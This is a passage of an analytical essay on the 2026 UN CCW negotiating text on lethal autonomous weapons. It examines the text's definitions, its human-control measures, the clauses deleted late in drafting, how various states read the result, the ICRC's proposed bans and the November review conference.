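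Choosing a capability test over a purpose test was sensible because so many weapons have more than one mode. Under a purpose test, a manufacturer could describe a search drone as a lock-on drone with a backup setting. The capability test also seems to cover a confirm-first drone that attacks anyway when its operator's answer doesn't arrive. Its drawback is breadth, since a Patriot battery would seem to meet it even when the crew approves every launch. That does little harm as long as the text regulates autonomous weapons instead of banning them all, because such a crew could easily show that people were in control.

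The exemption is harder to apply. It covers weapons whose users have picked a specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack must have picked the group themselves, and gave a particular formation as an example. The exemption does not apply if they have named only a category and the weapon selects which members to hit. So an officer who finds five rocket launchers parked in a wood and sends a munition to destroy those five is not using an autonomous weapon in the UN's sense, but an officer who sends the munition to find any launcher in the district is using one.

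The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in almost the same place as the United Nations text. Both have the same weakness, because a formation can be large. A rocket brigade scattered over thirty kilometres of farmland would seem to count as one, and the chair's explanation doesn't address this.

The definition excludes decision-support software as long as a person decides whether to attack. It therefore excludes Lavender, the Gospel and the Maven Smart System, however little time the person takes to decide. But the definition is not limited to hardware on the munition, so a supplier may not be able to avoid it by keeping its model in a data centre. If the model chose targets and a missile fired at them without anyone's approval, the model and the missile would arguably form the "functionally integrated combination" that the text describes.

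The December text calls on states to reduce automation bias, but mentions it only in connection with autonomous weapons. This is an odd place for it, because the people most exposed to automation bias are those who approve a machine's suggestions one after another, and most of them use systems that the definition of autonomous weapons excludes.

### What states should limit

The December text lists five measures through which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" means that the right amount and form of control depend on the circumstances. This was the United States' main objection to a single threshold.

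The first measure is a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The second is to restrict the operation so that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects. The restrictions cover the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself. For the munition that searches for rocket launchers, an officer might allow one strike on one type of launcher, in one valley, in the next 40 minutes.

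The text contains no figures. The ICRC told delegates that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", according to the United Nations transcript, and presented this as deliberate, or at least acceptable. An army could release fifty munitions over a whole province for a week, cap them at fifty strikes, and truthfully report that it had limited all four things. A separate clause prohibits using a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. That clause might rule out the plan, but lawyers would then be arguing about IHL, much as they would without the text.

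The limit on the number of engagements is the most useful of the four, because a cap of three strikes means the same thing however broadly a government defines an "attack". The chair's August suggestions left this limit out. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored, and the ICRC rejected the idea that the word "scale" already covered it.

Under the third measure, the weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning during operation. For example, a munition that finds no launchers may fly around a hill to look again, but it may not switch to attacking fuel trucks. The chair later preferred the word "material" to terms such as "substantially", which he thought ambiguous, though "material" is not obviously clearer.

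Under the fourth measure, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a jammed drone with a timer complies even though nobody can call it back. The wording realistically allows for jamming, but a timer set for 40 minutes would not protect a school bus that arrives after ten minutes.

Under the fifth, states "should" confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". A person is not an object, so this might have amounted to a recommendation not to target soldiers with autonomous weapons.

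Delegations also disagreed about whether states should adopt all the measures or could choose among them. The ICRC considered them all necessary, since they were already general and reflected existing military practice. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or think that a state had to adopt every one. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "inter alia" and "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Its concern is justified, because a commander who sets a time limit but no limit on area has adopted one of the measures without gaining much control.

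### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

In August the chair suggested reversing the order of the central phrase, and the change was kept. "Human" described both judgement and control in the older wording but describes only judgement in the newer one, so the control could come from something other than a person. Campaigners had first demanded "meaningful" control in 2013, but the rolling text was already using "context-appropriate" instead. The chair also replaced that adjective with a separate paragraph on context. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event from that week whose title includes the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

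Britain supported the change. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that human judgement in applying the law is what matters. For example, a software limit that stops a munition at the edge of a valley is a control even though no one is operating it at the time.

Israel had objected that joining the two words in the old phrase suggested a person continuously supervising the weapon. It argued that people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its operational parameters, plan its use and decide to activate it.

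Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the original order but accepted the new one because of the wording around it. Greece was satisfied that the text clearly had humans exercising the control, and Canada wanted to keep the part about people determining how much control an attack needs. Panama defended human control partly because a court must be able to identify who is responsible for a war crime. Bangladesh worried that a reference to people exercising control "directly or indirectly" could make their involvement remote or merely procedural.

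If the surrounding wording still requires people to exercise the control, the reversal changes less than its opponents feared. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes had accepted in 2016 that a machine, rather than a person, might intervene. The ICRC, which still calls for meaningful human control, agreed at the session that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. An officer who limits the munition to an empty valley exercises this control, but one who releases it over a market town may not, even while watching it on a screen.

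The more important argument was about what happens after launch. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicted the notion of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat can arrive within seconds. New Zealand and the ICRC were concerned that a person might determine that an attack would be lawful and then have no duty to make sure it stayed lawful. Singapore is right about incoming missiles, but a munition that circles for 40 minutes can leave time for a person to intervene. A rule could have required a working communications link where the situation allows one.

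### What disappeared in the last week

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening widely supported provisions, but it does not say which government sought each deletion. Austria also complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

The December text barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. The chair, In den Bosch, removed this paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, and that he feared "should" would water down obligations states already had, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September.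 Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to deal with the transfer of such weapons and the risk of their diversion.

His reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, but it leaves the text mainly about using weapons. The removal of "design and development" also shifts the focus toward use. If the software has learned to recognize earth banks instead of launchers, a rule addressed to the weapon's user applies only after the error is already in the weapon. Some protection remains, because the chair's summary of the final report still includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life.

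The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" do not appear in the December text. They were in the July 2026 draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which valued them as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. On 3 September the chair was still defending terms, probably these four, that some delegations said had no agreed meaning in IHL. The four words were gone by the time the text was adopted.

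That objection has some force for explainability, since nobody has settled how much of a neural network's behaviour an officer should be able to explain. It has much less force for reliability, which weapons testers routinely measure. The Pentagon's own AI principles include both "reliable" and "traceable", so if American diplomats opposed those words, they are unlikely to have thought them meaningless. They may not have wanted a UN document that let other governments hold the United States to its own policy.

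A smaller edit may matter as much. The December text required states to ensure that the people who command and operate these weapons understood what the weapons could and couldn't do. The chair changed this because understanding is difficult to ensure, and the text now requires only that the weapons' use and effects "can be understood". An army could meet this requirement by providing an accurate manual, even if the officer who launches the weapon has never read it.

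The narrowing of the law is less clear-cut. Human Rights Watch reports that the text now refers only to IHL. But the chair described the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Britain and Canada credited the United States with proposing wording of this kind. Panama had pointed out that human rights law also applies in war, so the phrase leaves some room for it. Still, the phrase is weaker than the UN General Assembly's resolution of the previous December, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which expressly affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons.

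### How Türkiye and Russia read the result

Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. Türkiye reads each "must" in the report as an obligation that a particular state already has. In its view, the references to control and human judgement add nothing to existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. It also holds that the clause on mission parameters does not rule out functions that a person authorized beforehand, including self-protection and navigation. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

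Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the main treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons. Türkiye reads the report's paragraph on legal reviews as leaving each state with whatever duty it had before. Two governments could therefore endorse the same text when only one of them is obliged to review a new drone.

At a meeting a week later, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparations for that conference. But Russia holds that states should decide for themselves the forms and methods of that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons can reduce harm.

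On that reading, almost any arrangement would count as human control. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia strike, Russia could call its operators' choice of gas station a method of human control. Other governments would have some grounds to disagree, because the final text specifies how people exercise control, but no one has the authority to settle the disagreement.

### The ICRC's two missing rules

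The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations and proposed two additions that would go beyond existing law.

The first is a ban on systems that target people. It would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have crews, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

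The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. Even where there are no civilians, some soldiers will be wounded, sick or trying to surrender, and the weapon must not attack them. The ICRC also fears that police would use such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

The reported quadcopter test near Bakhmut would clearly violate this rule, and so would an autonomous attack with the software that SkyFall is reportedly testing. The rule would put armies with too few soldiers at a real disadvantage, because they might want to use search drones against infantry in a trench when jamming prevents a pilot from attacking. But an army has a weak claim to attack those infantry by machine if it can't tell whether they are surrendering.

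The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and a weapon launched in the morning may not detect the change. Under this rule, a munition could search for rocket launchers but not for farm trucks that haul rockets.

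The ICRC cites the December text as an earlier version of this limit, though "military objects" is looser than "military by nature". The ICRC's rule would have prohibited programming a drone to look for propane tanks at a civilian gas station, whether or not the army was using the fuel. The rule can't prevent recognition errors, so the limits on area and time would still matter.

### The November conference

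The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had jointly called the conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations on a binding instrument.

According to Jurist, the members gave the Group of Governmental Experts a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

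Support for a binding instrument grew quickly during the year, by campaigners' counts. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the September session the count was 76, including 70 CCW members, or about 55% of the membership. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports 98 halfway through the November conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating an instrument. The counts may not measure quite the same commitment, and states that are open to a treaty are still far from ratifying it.

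Reactions were divided, as the conference had been. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss government calls the mandate "a significant step forward", alongside a news report in which campaigners call the outcome the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

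The Swiss have a point, since the GGE's previous task was to formulate elements and its new one is to draft an instrument. But Austria warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining differences, and the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028. Meanwhile, Ukraine and Russia are both developing drones that search for their own targets, and at their pace the technology could change a lot in two years.

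### Does existing law suffice?

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March. Much of the GGE's text restates existing rules, which supports their argument because a treaty that repeats those rules would change little. The ICRC itself told delegates that control over a weapon's effects was not a new standard but followed from existing rules. Opponents of a treaty can also say that the law's general terms can cover weapons nobody has built yet, whereas a detailed protocol might soon be out of date.

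The majority at the November conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In den Bosch told Reuters that some governments see gaps in accountability, because IHL places its duties on states and individuals, not on machines. This is the weaker part of their case, because commanders are already answerable for the weapons they use, even if a conviction may be hard to obtain.

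Austria made a better argument when it warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Every government in Geneva accepts that IHL applies, but they disagree about whether it requires a person to be able to stop a weapon after launch, whether a limit on area is compulsory, and who has to review a new design. If the law already required these things clearly, the governments that resist writing them down would lose nothing by doing so, and their resistance suggests that they expect the written version to constrain them. A government may also resist because it fears that a vague phrase will come to mean more than it agreed to, as Israel feared about "human judgement and control".

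The case for new law is strongest for the ICRC's two additions, because existing law contains neither. IHL does not forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking soldiers or a truck that is temporarily carrying rockets. Investigators must instead judge whether the particular attack was lawful, which requires knowing what the commander expected and what precautions were feasible. A ban on certain target profiles would be easier to enforce after the fact. Ukrainian experts say they recovered a drone with its list of target objects. If investigators recovered one with a profile for people, much of their evidence would be in the software. Checking beforehand would be far harder, since an army can load a new profile in minutes.

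A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 after the CCW had restricted the weapons but not banned them. Russia calls any other forum counterproductive. The landmine treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin without at least the United States and Russia. It could still bind dozens of armies that buy such weapons and put pressure on the companies that sell them, but it would not bind the armies whose drones and targeting software have caused most of the concern. Unless its drafters widened the definition of autonomous weapons, it would also not apply to an officer approving names from a list.
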